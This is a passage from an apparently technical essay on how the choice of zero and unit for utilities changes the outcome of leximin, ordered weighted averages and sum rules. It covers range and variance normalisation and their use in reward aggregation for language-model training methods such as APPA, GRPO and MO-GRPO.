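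Under rules that aren't separable, the zeros of people with no stake in the decision can also affect which option is chosen. Ogryczak gives an example with six scores per option, which we can read as six people's levels. The sixth person's level is 0.3 in every option. One option gives each of the other five people 1.0, while the main alternatives give four of them 1.2 and one of them 0.3. A common method maximises the lowest level and breaks ties by the total. Because of the sixth person, the lowest level is 0.3 in every option, so the method picks one of the unequal options, which total 5.4 rather than 5.3. If we move the sixth person's zero so that their level is 1.5 in every option, the method picks the equal option. Leximin picks the equal option in both cases.

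### Why flatter weights depend less on the zero

An OWA's choice can also change with s, but it picks some options over narrower ranges of s, and sometimes its choice doesn't change at all. The table gives the values of s for which each rule picks each option. At the boundaries, options tie under the OWAs.

| Rule | a | b | c | d and e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | below −0.5 | −0.5 to just below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | above 0.8 |
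| OWA, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | below −0.575 | −0.575 to 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| OWA, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | below −0.8 | never | above −0.8 | never |
| OWA, weights 5/9 and 4/9 | never | never | always | never |
| Sum rule | never | never | always | never |

For two people, we can split the OWA into a part that depends on the zeros and a part that doesn't:

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ = w₂(r₁ + r₂) + (w₁ − w₂)r₁.

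Moving a zero cannot change how the options compare on the total, but it can change how they compare on the lowest level, r₁. The r₁ term has a weight of only w₁ − w₂, which is 0.4 for weights of 0.7 and 0.3, 0.2 for weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0 for equal weights.

With more people, Ogryczak (2008), in *Reference Point Method with Importance Weighted Partial Achievements*, writes the OWA as a weighted sum of the lowest level, the total of the two lowest levels, the total of the three lowest, and so on. The total of the k lowest levels has weight wₖ − wₖ₊₁, and the total for the whole group has weight wₙ. Only this last total ranks the options the same way whatever zeros are chosen. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) makes a similar observation about scoring functions that combine a worst-case term with a sum. The reference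 point affects the ordering of the options only through the worst-case term, and several reference points generally produce the same ordering. So one usually cannot work out from the ordering which zeros the rule used.

Comparing the sizes of the two people's changes shows whether the OWA's ranking of two options depends on the zeros. From b to c, Ana gains 0.2 and Ben loses 0.1. The zeros least favourable to c make Ben worse off in both options, so his loss gets the larger weight, w₁. Option c still wins if w₂ · 0.2 is greater than w₁ · 0.1, that is, if w₁/w₂ is less than 2. In general, if one person gains and the other loses, moving the zeros can reverse the ranking only if w₁/w₂ exceeds the ratio of the larger change to the smaller.

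This explains the whole table. The ratio of changes is 2 between b and c and between c and d, and 4/3 between a and c. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have a ratio of 2.33, which is high enough for every option to win at some s. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have a ratio of 1.5, so a can still overtake c, but b and d cannot. Weights of 5/9 and 4/9 have a ratio of 1.25, so c always wins. Leximin acts like an OWA with an unlimited weight ratio, so changing the zeros can reverse any leximin verdict where interests conflict.

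Weights that are more robust to the choice of zero therefore give less priority to the worse off. With weights of 5/9 and 4/9, a unit for the worse-off person counts only 1.25 times as much as a unit for the better-off person. Someone who thinks the worse off deserve much more priority than that cannot use flatter weights to achieve robustness to the zero.

The zeros also affect how impartial an OWA is. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) requires a fair solution to treat identical users similarly, and relies on sorting to ensure this. But if s is below −1, Ben has the lower level in every option, so an OWA with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 maximises 0.7 times Ben's utility plus 0.3 times Ana's, as if the designer had assigned the heavier weight to Ben by name.

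### Stretching one person's scale

If we keep both zeros at s = 0, where Ana's and Ben's worst options have level 0, and multiply Ben's utilities by a positive factor m, his levels become m, 0.5m, 0.4m, 0 and 0.

In a, Ana has 0 and Ben has m, so Ana is worse off for every m. In d and e, Ben is worse off for every m. Stretching Ben's scale changes the size of the gap in a but not in d or e. In b, Ana has 0.6 and Ben has 0.5m, so Ana becomes worse off when m exceeds 1.2. In c, this happens when m exceeds 2. In general, stretching a scale cannot move anyone across zero. If one person is above zero and the other is below it, only the gap between them can change, but if both are on the same side, a large enough change of unit can reverse their order.

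| m | Worse off in b | Worse off in c | Leximin | OWA, 0.7 and 0.3 | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ben | Ben | b | d or e | d or e |
| 0.6 | Ben | Ben | b | c | c |
| 1 | Ben | Ben | b | b | c |
| 1.8 | Ana | Ben | c | c | a |
| 4 | Ana | Ana | c | a | a |

In the first three rows, the worse-off person in each option stays the same, and only the gaps vary. Leximin picks b in all three, while the choices of the other two rules change. Leximin switches to c at m = 1.5, when Ben's level in c reaches Ana's in b. It never picks a, d or e, because someone has level 0 in each of them and both people are above 0 in b.

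The sum rule can pick every option except b, which needs m to be above 2 to beat c but below 1.2 to beat a. *Reference Point Methods and Approximation in Multicriteria Optimization* (Büsing, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2012) describes the same limitation in a route planner. Three routes have fuel use and travel time of (10, 1), (6, 6) and (1, 10), where lower numbers are better. The balanced route, (6, 6), never has the lowest weighted sum, whatever the weights on fuel and time, although many drivers might prefer it.

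As m rises, the OWA picks c, then b, then c again, because Ben's unit affects both the size of his loss and who is worse off. At m = 0.6, Ben is worse off in both b and c, but he loses only 0.06 in moving from b to c. That loss, weighted by 0.7, is smaller than Ana's gain of 0.2 weighted by 0.3. At m = 1, his loss is 0.1 and outweighs her gain. At m = 1.8, Ana is worse off in b. Moving to c raises the lowest level by 0.12 and lowers the highest by 0.1, so the OWA picks c again.

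In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Aziz (2019) observes that the sum rule favours the people whose utilities are scaled up the most, while an egalitarian rule favours the person whose utilities are scaled down the most. The table fits this, because as Ben's scale grows, the sum rule moves from his worst options to his best, while leximin moves from b to c, which he likes less.

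For leximin, however, the observation depends on levels being above zero. Suppose we measure both people's utilities from their best options instead, so that Ana has −1, −0.4, −0.2, 0 and 0, and Ben has 0, −0.5, −0.6, −1 and −1. This subtracts 1 from everybody's utilities and leaves s at 0, so leximin still picks b. Tripling Ben's numbers now lowers his levels in b and c to −1.5 and −1.8, and leximin picks a, his favourite. When we measured from the worst options, the same change of unit made leximin pick c, because it kept Ben's worst options at 0 instead of his best.

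On a graph with Ana's utility on one axis and Ben's on the other, the points where they are equally well off form a straight line. Moving Ben's zero shifts this line without turning it, and stretching his scale turns it around the point where both have level 0. Kaliszewski, in *Weight versus reference point multiple criteria decision making methods*, finds corresponding patterns when a decision-maker searches among options. Changing the reference point produces a "forest" of parallel lines, and changing the weights produces a "fan".

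Which options the unit can justify depends on the centre of the fan. With both people's best options at 0, leximin picks d or e when m is 0.1, c when m is 0.5, b when m is 1 and a when m is 3, so the unit alone can now justify every option. Büsing and colleagues prove a related result for methods that minimise the distance from a reference point at least as good as the best attainable value on every criterion. If the distance gives enough emphasis to the largest weighted shortfall, any given Pareto-optimal solution can be selected by a suitable choice of weights.

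A common unit would remove this freedom, but people's preferences may be compatible with more than one. Caradonna and Raines show that, for preferences over lotteries, different units lead to Harsanyi's sum of utilities, to the Nash rule that multiplies utilities, or to relative utilitarianism. They conclude that choosing among these units requires further economic or normative considerations.

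## Range normalisation

One way to settle both the zero and the unit is to take them from each person's own best and worst options. Range normalisation gives a person's worst option the value 0 and their best option the value 1, so that

vᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − lowest uᵢ) / (highest uᵢ − lowest uᵢ).

The result doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of the person's original scale. Ana's normalised utility of 0.6 for b means she is indifferent between b and a lottery that gives her best option with probability 0.6 and her worst option otherwise.

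In the five-option example, Ana's and Ben's utilities both run from 0 to 10, so range normalisation divides them by 10 and sets s at 0. Leximin still picks b, which gives Ben 0.5 and Ana 0.6.

The recipe also removes the effects of choice noise and of the arbitrary constant in learned utilities. For example, normalising the shrunken utilities that a Bradley–Terry model learned from Ben's noisy choices again gives 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0 and 0. So leximin can always run on range-normalised utilities, but it is still unclear whether Ana's 0.6 and Ben's 0.5 are any evidence of which of them is worse off.

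### Leximin over lotteries

Adding up range-normalised utilities gives relative utilitarianism, which Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived in *Relative Utilitarianism* from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. Sprumont (2012) objects in *On relative egalitarianism* that this rule ignores whether procedures are fair. If two people rank two options in opposite ways, every lottery between the options has a total of 1, so under this rule tossing a coin is no better than giving one person their way. Relative egalitarianism applies leximin to the same normalised utilities and ranks the coin toss higher because it gives both people 0.5.

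Option b wins for Ana and Ben only when the system has to choose one option for certain. A lottery with a 2/7 chance of a and a 5/7 chance of c gives each of them 4/7, or about 0.57, which is more than the 0.5 Ben gets from b. A lottery with a 1/4 chance of a and a 3/4 chance of c is also better than b, since it gives Ana 0.6 and Ben 0.55.

Sprumont traces the idea to a 1975 paper on bargaining by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. In their setting, two people receive a fallback outcome if they fail to agree. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both the same fraction of the largest gain each could get over the fallback, and makes that fraction as large as possible. If the fallback left Ana and Ben at their worst levels, the solution would be the lottery that gives each of them 4/7, but it could differ if the fallback left one of them above their worst level, because it measures gains from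 the fallback.

Haruo Imai used leximin to extend the solution to any number of people in 1983. With three people, requiring equal fractions can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the normalised utilities are (1, 0, 1) in one option, (0, 1, 1) in another and (0, 0, 0) in a third. The only lottery that gives everyone the same fraction is the third option for certain, which is the worst for all three. Leximin instead selects a fair coin toss between the first two options, which gives expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5, 1).

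### Sprumont's five axioms

Sprumont proves that relative egalitarianism is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. Three of them, the Pareto principle, Anonymity and Separability, apply the strong Pareto, anonymity and separability conditions from the earlier characterisations of leximin to people's preferences instead of their utility levels. The other two are:

- Preference for Compromise: suppose some people prefer x to y and everybody else prefers y to x. If everyone finds z better than the one they like less, and no better than the other, then z is at least as good as the socially worse of x and y.
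- Independence of Inessential Expansions: adding options doesn't change the ranking of the old ones if nobody finds a new option better than their previous best or worse than their previous worst.

The Pareto principle and Independence of Inessential Expansions together ensure that only range-normalised utilities matter. Suppose a larger decision combines the options from two separate decisions, and each person finds the best options in the two sets equally good and the worst equally bad. Combining the sets then changes nobody's best or worst utility, so the ranking within each set stays the same. An option from one set ties with any option from the other that has the same normalised utilities, because everybody is indifferent between them. The two decisions must therefore rank the same normalised utilities in the same way.

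Options b and c show how leximin follows. We can add an option c′ that swaps the two people's levels in c, so that Ana has 0.4 and Ben has 0.8. This is an inessential expansion, and anonymity makes c and c′ tie. Ana's 0.6 and Ben's 0.5 in b each lie between that person's levels in c and c′, so b is a compromise between c and c′ and must be at least as good as c. An option with 0.55 for Ana and 0.45 for Ben would also be at least as good as c, for the same reason. Both people prefer b to that option, so b is strictly better than c.

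The argument would also apply to an option that gave both people 0.41. Sprumont acknowledges that a compromise in his sense can be very poor, with everybody barely above the worse of the two extremes. Preference for Compromise thus plays much the same role as Hammond equity, which also ignores the sizes of gains and losses. The other four axioms favour the option with the higher minimum level even without Separability, which matters only for breaking ties among three or more people.

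Sprumont sees no compelling ethical reason for Independence of Inessential Expansions. He justifies it mainly by "practical convenience", since under it the ranking changes only when somebody's best or worst option does. This is a large concession, because the other four axioms leave open which numbers leximin should sort. He gives an example of a rule that satisfies those four, where a person's level in an option is the share of all possible lotteries that they like no better than that option. For the five options, leximin applied to these shares picks c instead of b.

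### An option that nobody would choose

A new option f has a utility of 5 for Ana and −10 for Ben on their original scales. Both of them like f less than b. Adding f leaves Ana's range the same but doubles Ben's.

| Option | Ana | Ben before | Ben after | Lowest before | Lowest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, Ana | 0, Ana |
| b | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5, Ben | 0.6, Ana |
| c | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4, Ben | 0.7, Ben |
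| d and e | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0, Ben | 0.5, Ben |
| f | 0.5 | – | 0 | – | 0, Ben |

Adding f changes leximin's choice from b to c, and Ana replaces Ben as the worse-off person in b. Independence of Inessential Expansions doesn't prevent this, because f is worse for Ben than any option previously on the list. The choice also changes from b to c under an OWA with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Ana prefers c to b, so she has a reason to propose f even though she would never want it chosen.

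Relative utilitarianism has the same weakness. With f on the list, c only ties with d and e. If Ben's utility for f were −11, d and e would come first. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, point out that adding an option that one person likes best can also reverse the ranking of other options, a reversal they call arguably unsatisfactory. For example, if f were replaced by an option with a utility of 20 for Ana and 0 for Ben, Ana's levels in b and c would fall to 0.3 and 0.4, and leximin would again move from b to c.

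For language models, the option set is especially unclear, because a reward model can score any text. Suppose a developer samples eight responses to a prompt and normalises each group's rewards by that group's highest and lowest rewards among the eight. One terrible response could act like f, and a different sample might change which group counts as the worst off.

Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, distinguish the menu, which contains the options available now, from the larger set of all possible options. They show that relative utilitarianism can use the range from either set if one of Arrow's requirements is weakened. With the menu range, the ranking of two options can change when the menu does, whereas with the wider range it can depend on people's preferences about unavailable options. The choice of range also affects leximin. If f is possible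 but unavailable, leximin favours b under the menu range and c under the wider range.

Someone who is indifferent between all the options has a range of zero, which cannot be used as a divisor. Sprumont gives such a person 1 everywhere, and Peitler and Schlag give them 0. This choice does not affect how leximin or the sum rule ranks the options. But under maximin a 0 would make every option tie, and under an OWA the choice could change which weights the other people receive.

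### Symmetric recipes and unequal stakes

Range normalisation looks fair because it applies the same rule to everyone. Sen objected in 1970 that other rules are equally symmetric. For example, we could set the utility of each person's worst option to 0 and scale their utilities over the five options to add up to 1. The table compares this rule with range normalisation and with the shares of lotteries from Sprumont's example.

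| Recipe | b: Ana, Ben | c: Ana, Ben | Worse off in b | Leximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst is 0, best is 1 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.40 | Ben | b |
| Worst is 0, total is 1 | 0.18, 0.26 | 0.24, 0.21 | Ana | c |
| Share of lotteries liked no better | 0.27, 0.79 | 0.77, 0.58 | Ana | c |

All three recipes use only a person's own preferences, not their name, so symmetry alone cannot show whether Ana or Ben is worse off in b.

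Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, list many critics of the zero–one rule besides Sen, including Arrow and the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who used the rule to question whether well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. In one case they cite, from Luce and Raiffa, a rich and a poor person face small gambles over a dollar. If these gambles are the only options, winning the dollar raises each person's normalised utility from 0 to 1. Relative utilitarianism then treats the dollar as equally important to both. Relative egalitarianism goes further and treats a rich person who loses as exactly as badly off as a poor person who loses.

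An example that Peitler and Schlag take from David Pearce shows how serious this can be. Five children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Since these are the only options, range normalisation assigns each child 0 in the option that is worse for them and 1 in the other. The sum rule picks x, by 4 to 1. Leximin also picks x, because the lowest level is 0 in both options and the second-lowest is 1 in x and 0 in y. Leximin therefore ranks one extra toy for each of four children above the fifth child's life, even though it is meant to give priority to the worst off.

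Peitler and Schlag remedy this by including possible but unavailable options in which one of the first four children dies. These options widen those children's ranges, so losing a toy barely lowers their normalised utilities. All five children are then close to 1 under y, while the fifth is still at 0 under x, so both rules pick y.

A wider range doesn't help with people who are easily satisfied. Suppose two people divide 100 units of income, and each person's best outcome is to get all of it. One person's utility is proportional to income, while the other's is proportional to its square root. An income of 25 units gives the first person a normalised level of 0.25 and the second a level of 0.5. Leximin gives the first person about 62 units and the second about 38, which puts both at about 0.62. The sum rule divides the income even less equally, at 75 to 25.

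If these utilities come from choices among lotteries, the square root means only that the second person is more averse to risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that range normalisation nevertheless puts the more risk-averse person at a higher level at every income in between. They find this unintuitive, since people tend to think of risk aversion as a burden. Under leximin, the normalisation also leaves that person with less income.

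### Which defences extend to levels

According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, advocates of the zero–one rule have often replied that treating everyone's best and worst options as equivalent is a matter of fairness, not a factual claim about what people feel. Karni and Weymark develop this reply for sums. They measure the strength of a person's preference by the change in the probability of that person's best option. For Ben, for example, going from c to b is worth a rise of 10 percentage points in that probability. They then explicitly make the normative judgement that equal changes in probability count equally for everybody, which treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being.

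This judgement concerns gains and losses, so it doesn't establish who is worse off, which is the comparison leximin requires. Their impartiality axiom even conflicts with leximin, because it requires a tie when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. If Ana had 0.2 and Ben 0.8 in one option, and both had 0.5 in another, the axiom would make the options tie, but leximin ranks the second higher.

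Leximin requires a judgement about utility levels, which Edi Karni made in 1998. As Karni and Weymark describe it, he assumed that people have the same utility when they have the same chance of getting their best option and otherwise get their worst. He used this assumption to support relative utilitarianism, but it is also enough for leximin. It is harder to accept than the judgement about gains, because someone might agree to give the rich and the poor person equal influence over who wins the dollar without agreeing that they are equally badly off if they lose.

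Leximin depends only on utility levels, so a defender of relative egalitarianism has to show only that equal probabilities mean equal levels, not that probabilities measure the sizes of gains.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, avoid the normative question by asking how a planner's choices reveal the rate at which the planner trades one person's chance of their best option against another's. They state conditions under which this rate is always one to one. But the rate gives no information about utility levels, so it doesn't help with leximin either.

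Dhillon and Mertens offer a different defence, which is to fix the option set in advance. As Sprumont explains, their set contains every option that is feasible and just, in the weak sense of being ethically acceptable. Nobody can then change the result by adding f, because f is either already in the set or excluded. If the set is wide enough, a dollar also covers only a tiny part of the rich person's range. Dhillon and Mertens give up the part of Arrow's independence condition that makes the social ranking insensitive to the intensity of preferences, so other options can help measure how much a choice matters to someone.

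The protection against f also applies to leximin, but a wide range makes leximin more sensitive to errors in the zero. Suppose that the five options cover only a hundredth of each person's full range, with both people's levels running from 0.70 to 0.71. Overestimating all of Ben's levels by 0.002 then has the same effect as setting s at 0.2, and leximin switches from b to c. An error of 0.009 switches it to d or e. Such errors don't affect the sum rule. It also tolerates large errors in the unit, and chooses c unless we shrink Ben's unit by more than half or stretch it by more than a third.

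The fixed set must also allow comparisons between people. Relative utilitarianism requires the distance from worst to best to count equally for Ana and Ben, while relative egalitarianism requires their worst options to be equally bad and their best equally good. It is more plausible that people's worst acceptable lives are equally bad than that their worst heating settings are, but someone with a chronic illness may be worse off than others at both ends of the range.

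### Rewards between 0 and 1

AI systems often keep rewards between 0 and 1, which can look like range normalisation. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) trains one language model to reflect the opinions of several groups. The groups are countries in one dataset and demographic groups in the United States in the other. In one task, the model states what share of people would choose each answer to a survey question, and in another it ranks the answers. Each group keeps its survey data private. A smaller model predicts that group's answers, and the group's reward is the similarity between this prediction and the language model's output.

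The training algorithm combines these rewards into one number. APPA keeps a running average h of each group's rewards, updated by adding 80 per cent of the old average to 20 per cent of the latest result. It gives each group a weight proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1), so a group whose average is 0.1 lower gets about 2.7 times the weight. The combined reward is the logarithm of the average of exp(weight × reward) across the groups. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, APPA switches to a plain average.

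Srewa and colleagues compare this with always using the plain average and with always using the lowest reward. The table shows the worst-off group's score in some of their tests.

| Groups, task and model | Untrained | Plain average | Lowest reward | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, answer shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.672 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Countries, ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
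| US groups, ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US groups, ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| US groups, ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.218 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improves the worst-off group's score by up to 28 per cent over the plain average. The second row shows a gain of this size, but training on the plain average had lowered that group's score below the untrained model's, so APPA's gain over the untrained model is about 6 per cent. In the last two rows, using the lowest reward gave the worst-off group a slightly higher score than APPA did.

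All these scores lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't mean that every group's worst outcome scores 0. When the answers have a natural order, as on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the main reward for predicted shares is

1 − W/(K − 1).

Here K is the number of possible answers, and W is the average number of steps we would have to move the predicted answers to match the group's. Suppose a question has five answers, and everyone in one group chooses the first while another group is spread evenly over all five. The worst prediction for the unanimous group puts everyone on the fifth answer, which makes W 4 and the reward 0. The worst prediction for the divided group puts everyone at one end, which makes W 2, so this group can never score below 0.5.

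Now suppose that the language model predicts that everybody chooses the middle answer.

| Group | Lowest possible reward | Reward for the middle answer | Reward after range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Divided | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The unanimous group has the lower raw reward, but the divided group is worse off after range normalisation. If the 0.2 gap in raw rewards persisted across questions, APPA would give the unanimous group about seven times the weight of the divided one.

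## Variance normalisation

Variance normalisation uses every option on the list instead of only a person's best and worst. For a person with utilities uᵢ over n options, let mᵢ be the mean of those utilities and

σᵢ = √( [(uᵢ(x₁) − mᵢ)² + … + (uᵢ(xₙ) − mᵢ)²] / n ).

Variance normalisation divides each person i's utilities by their standard deviation, σᵢ, which measures how widely the utilities spread around their mean. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then 1 for everyone.

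This fixes a unit but not a zero. The sum rule needs nothing more, but leximin and OWAs do. The usual choice is to put each person's zero at their mean, which gives

zᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / σᵢ.

Statisticians call this a z-score. In the five-option example, Ana's mean is 6.8 and Ben's is 3.8, and both standard deviations are about 3.71.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1.83 | 1.67 | −1.83, Ana |
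| b | −0.22 | 0.32 | −0.22, Ana |
| c | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.05, Ben |
| d and e | 0.86 | −1.02 | −1.02, Ben |

Leximin now picks c, whereas it picked b after range normalisation, and Ana has replaced Ben as the worse-off person in b. The two people have equal ranges and equal standard deviations, so each normalisation rescales both people's utilities by the same factor, and only the change in their zeros matters. On the range-normalised scale, Ana's mean is 0.68 and Ben's is 0.38. Setting each person's zero at their mean therefore makes the relative shift s equal to 0.3, which is in the interval where leximin picks c.

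### Copies of an option

Removing e changes the leximin choice to b, although it is hard to see why it should, since Ana and Ben are each indifferent between d and e. The choice changes because d and e are Ana's favourites and Ben's least favourites, so without e her mean falls from 6.8 to 6 and his rises from 3.8 to 4.75. Ana's z-scores are then 0 for b and 0.53 for c, while Ben's are 0.07 and −0.21, so leximin picks b.

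Extra copies have the opposite effect. Once the list contains fourteen copies of d, counting d and e themselves, leximin picks d. Each copy raises Ana's mean and lowers Ben's, which makes Ana look worse off relative to Ben. She could get her favourite option by proposing it many times with trivial differences.

Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares five normalisation methods, of which only range normalisation is unaffected by adding copies of an option. One remedy is to weight the options so that all copies of d split a single weight between them. This requires deciding how similar two options must be to count as copies, and leximin's choice may depend on where that threshold is set.

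### One liked option or five

Variance normalisation also changes how much a person's likes and dislikes count. Suppose Mira and Tom choose among ten heating schedules. Mira likes only one, and Tom likes five others. Each has a utility of 1 for a liked schedule and 0 for the rest.

| Person | Standard deviation | z-score of a liked schedule | z-score of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira, who likes one | 0.3 | 3.00 | −0.33 |
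| Tom, who likes five | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Getting a liked schedule instead of a disliked one is worth 3.33 to Mira and 2 to Tom, although range normalisation would count both as 1. This larger unit favours Mira under the sum rule, which picks her schedule by 2.00 to 0.67. Leximin uses the same z-scores but picks one of Tom's schedules, because Tom gets −1 if he misses out and Mira gets only −0.33. Setting the zero at each person's average favours Tom here, because he likes half the schedules, so his average is high and a disliked schedule puts him far below it.

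### The argument from equal say

The main defence of variance normalisation is *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020). It is mostly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. This person gives each theory a credence (a probability that it is true) and picks the option with the highest expected value across the theories. The theories' scales are no more comparable than Ana's and Ben's. The principle of equal say requires that theories with equal credence have equal influence over decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues claim that variance normalisation is the most plausible way to give equal say to individuals too.

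They first use examples to reject some rival methods. One equalises the distance from the mean to the best option, and another equalises the distance from the worst option to the mean. Sen's proposal to make utilities add up to 1, as an alternative to the zero–one rule, amounts to the second. Both methods treat mirror-image preferences differently. A person with one terrible option and many good ones gets a different unit from a person with one excellent option and many bad ones.

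In their example against range normalisation, Sophie can save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent in a theory that forbids all lies. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony on the first, so she must not lie. Variance normalisation gives less weight to a theory that sorts nearly everything into two classes, just as it gave Tom's preferences a smaller unit than Mira's.

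The first formal argument treats a utility function over n options as a point in n-dimensional space. If someone is indifferent between all the options, their point lies on the line where all coordinates are equal, and they have no influence under the sum rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure influence by the distance from this line. The nearest point on it has every coordinate equal to the person's mean utility, so the distance is √n · σᵢ. They give the distance as σᵢ, without the √n, but this factor is the same for everyone, so equal distances still mean equal standard deviations.

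The second argument starts from voting power, the chance that a vote decides an election. Suppose a theory receives a tiny amount of credence and we know nothing about how the rest is divided. The chance that this changes the decision between options x and y is proportional to |u(x) − u(y)|. If it does, the theory's utility rises by |u(x) − u(y)|, so the expected gain is proportional to (u(x) − u(y))². The average of these squares over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so theories have equal expected gains only if their utilities have equal variances.

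Both arguments depend on how we make "influence" precise.

| Measure of influence | What the recipe equalises |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from indifference | Standard deviation |
| Distances on each option, added up | Average distance from the median |
| Largest distance on any option | Range |
| Chance of changing the decision | Average distance between two options |
| Expected gain from changing the decision | Standard deviation |

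Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure. They favour variance because it is the only statistic that both arguments support. The second argument seems stronger, since power over decisions that a person hardly cares about is worth little to them. Armstrong, who worked with them on the problem, says he doesn't fully understand what variance normalisation means, and he points out that the crude range method has better formal properties.

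### Within one decision or across many

A narrow recipe computes its statistics from the options in the current decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that all narrow recipes can produce cycles. Their example uses three theories, but it works equally well with three groups of people.

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

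If only two options are available, a narrow recipe gives everybody the same gap between the option they prefer and the other one, so the sum rule becomes a majority vote. B beats A by 70 per cent to 30, C beats B by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 60 to 40, which is a cycle. Leximin has the same cycle because everybody is at one of the same two levels, and leximin prefers the option that puts fewer people at the lower one.

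A broad recipe instead uses one unit for all the decisions that might arise. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would set everybody's average variance across these decisions to 1, weighting each decision by its prior probability. This avoids such cycles and lets a decision matter more to one person than to another, which a narrow recipe rules out. They concede that it is harder to use, because one has to know roughly how the available options compare with all the others that might have come up. They don't consider this decisive because they are looking for a criterion of right action, but a system's designer needs a procedure that can run. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) makes the idea computable by averaging the variance over the states that a learning agent can encounter.

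The result depends on how the variance is averaged. Armstrong considers whole plans, which specify what to do in every situation. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to arrive in blue or black ink, and nobody cares which. If we count plans that treat the two colours differently, bad choices for one colour partly cancel good choices for the other, and the variance across plans halves. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation multiplies the person's normalised utilities by 1.41. If this happened only to Ben, the sum rule would switch from c to a in the five-option example. Averaging the variances within each decision avoids the problem, because splitting one decision into two equally likely copies leaves the average unchanged.

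A rank-based rule also needs a broad zero, one that stays the same across decisions. Suppose Ana's utilities are 1 and 3 in one decision, and 11 and 13 in another. Measuring from her mean within each decision turns both pairs into −1 and 1. Leximin would then treat her as equally badly off at 1 and at 11, although by her own preferences she is much worse off at 1.

### Influence and welfare level

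Neither formal argument for equal say determines a zero. Adding 10 to all of Ben's utilities moves his point parallel to the diagonal, so its distance from the diagonal stays the same, as do the differences between his utilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that there is no need to normalise the means and that setting them to zero is merely convenient. That is true when utilities are added, but under leximin setting the means to zero changed the choice from b to c.

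One could try to extend the principle to leximin, which follows the preferences of anyone who is worst off in every option. Setting everyone's mean utility to zero prevents this kind of dictatorship, because someone who was below everybody else in every option would also have a lower mean.

But this protection is hard to reconcile with the reasons for using leximin. A tenant with chronic pain may be worse off than the others at every temperature. An egalitarian wants the rule to follow the tenant's preferences for that reason, but z-scores make her average equal to everyone else's. An OWA with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is also designed to give people unequal influence.

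Whether equal say can help depends on what the numbers are for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three aims:

- to state how people's utilities really compare
- to adjust a real comparison for fairness, for example so that a person with enormously strong preferences doesn't always prevail
- to reach an equitable agreement where no real comparison exists.

They disagree about whether equal say bears on the first aim, but think it clearly bears on the other two. Leximin over z-scores could serve the third, because it would keep anyone from falling too far below their own average, which is a reasonable goal for a compromise. Giving priority to the worst off requires the first aim, since someone may be at their own average and still be badly off.

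### Standardised rewards in language-model training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for language models, already uses z-scores. For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses and a reward function scores them. Each response's advantage is the z-score of its reward within the group, and training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually sum them before computing the z-score, so the reward with the largest variance dominates.

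*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) standardises each reward separately and then adds the z-scores. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the ordinary GRPO advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Under MO-GRPO both correlations are 0.71, and with K uncorrelated rewards each correlation is 1/√K. This is a version of equal say, with the normalisation computed within a single decision.

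One test was English-to-Japanese translation, with separate rewards for accuracy and readability. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's.

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO on the total | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
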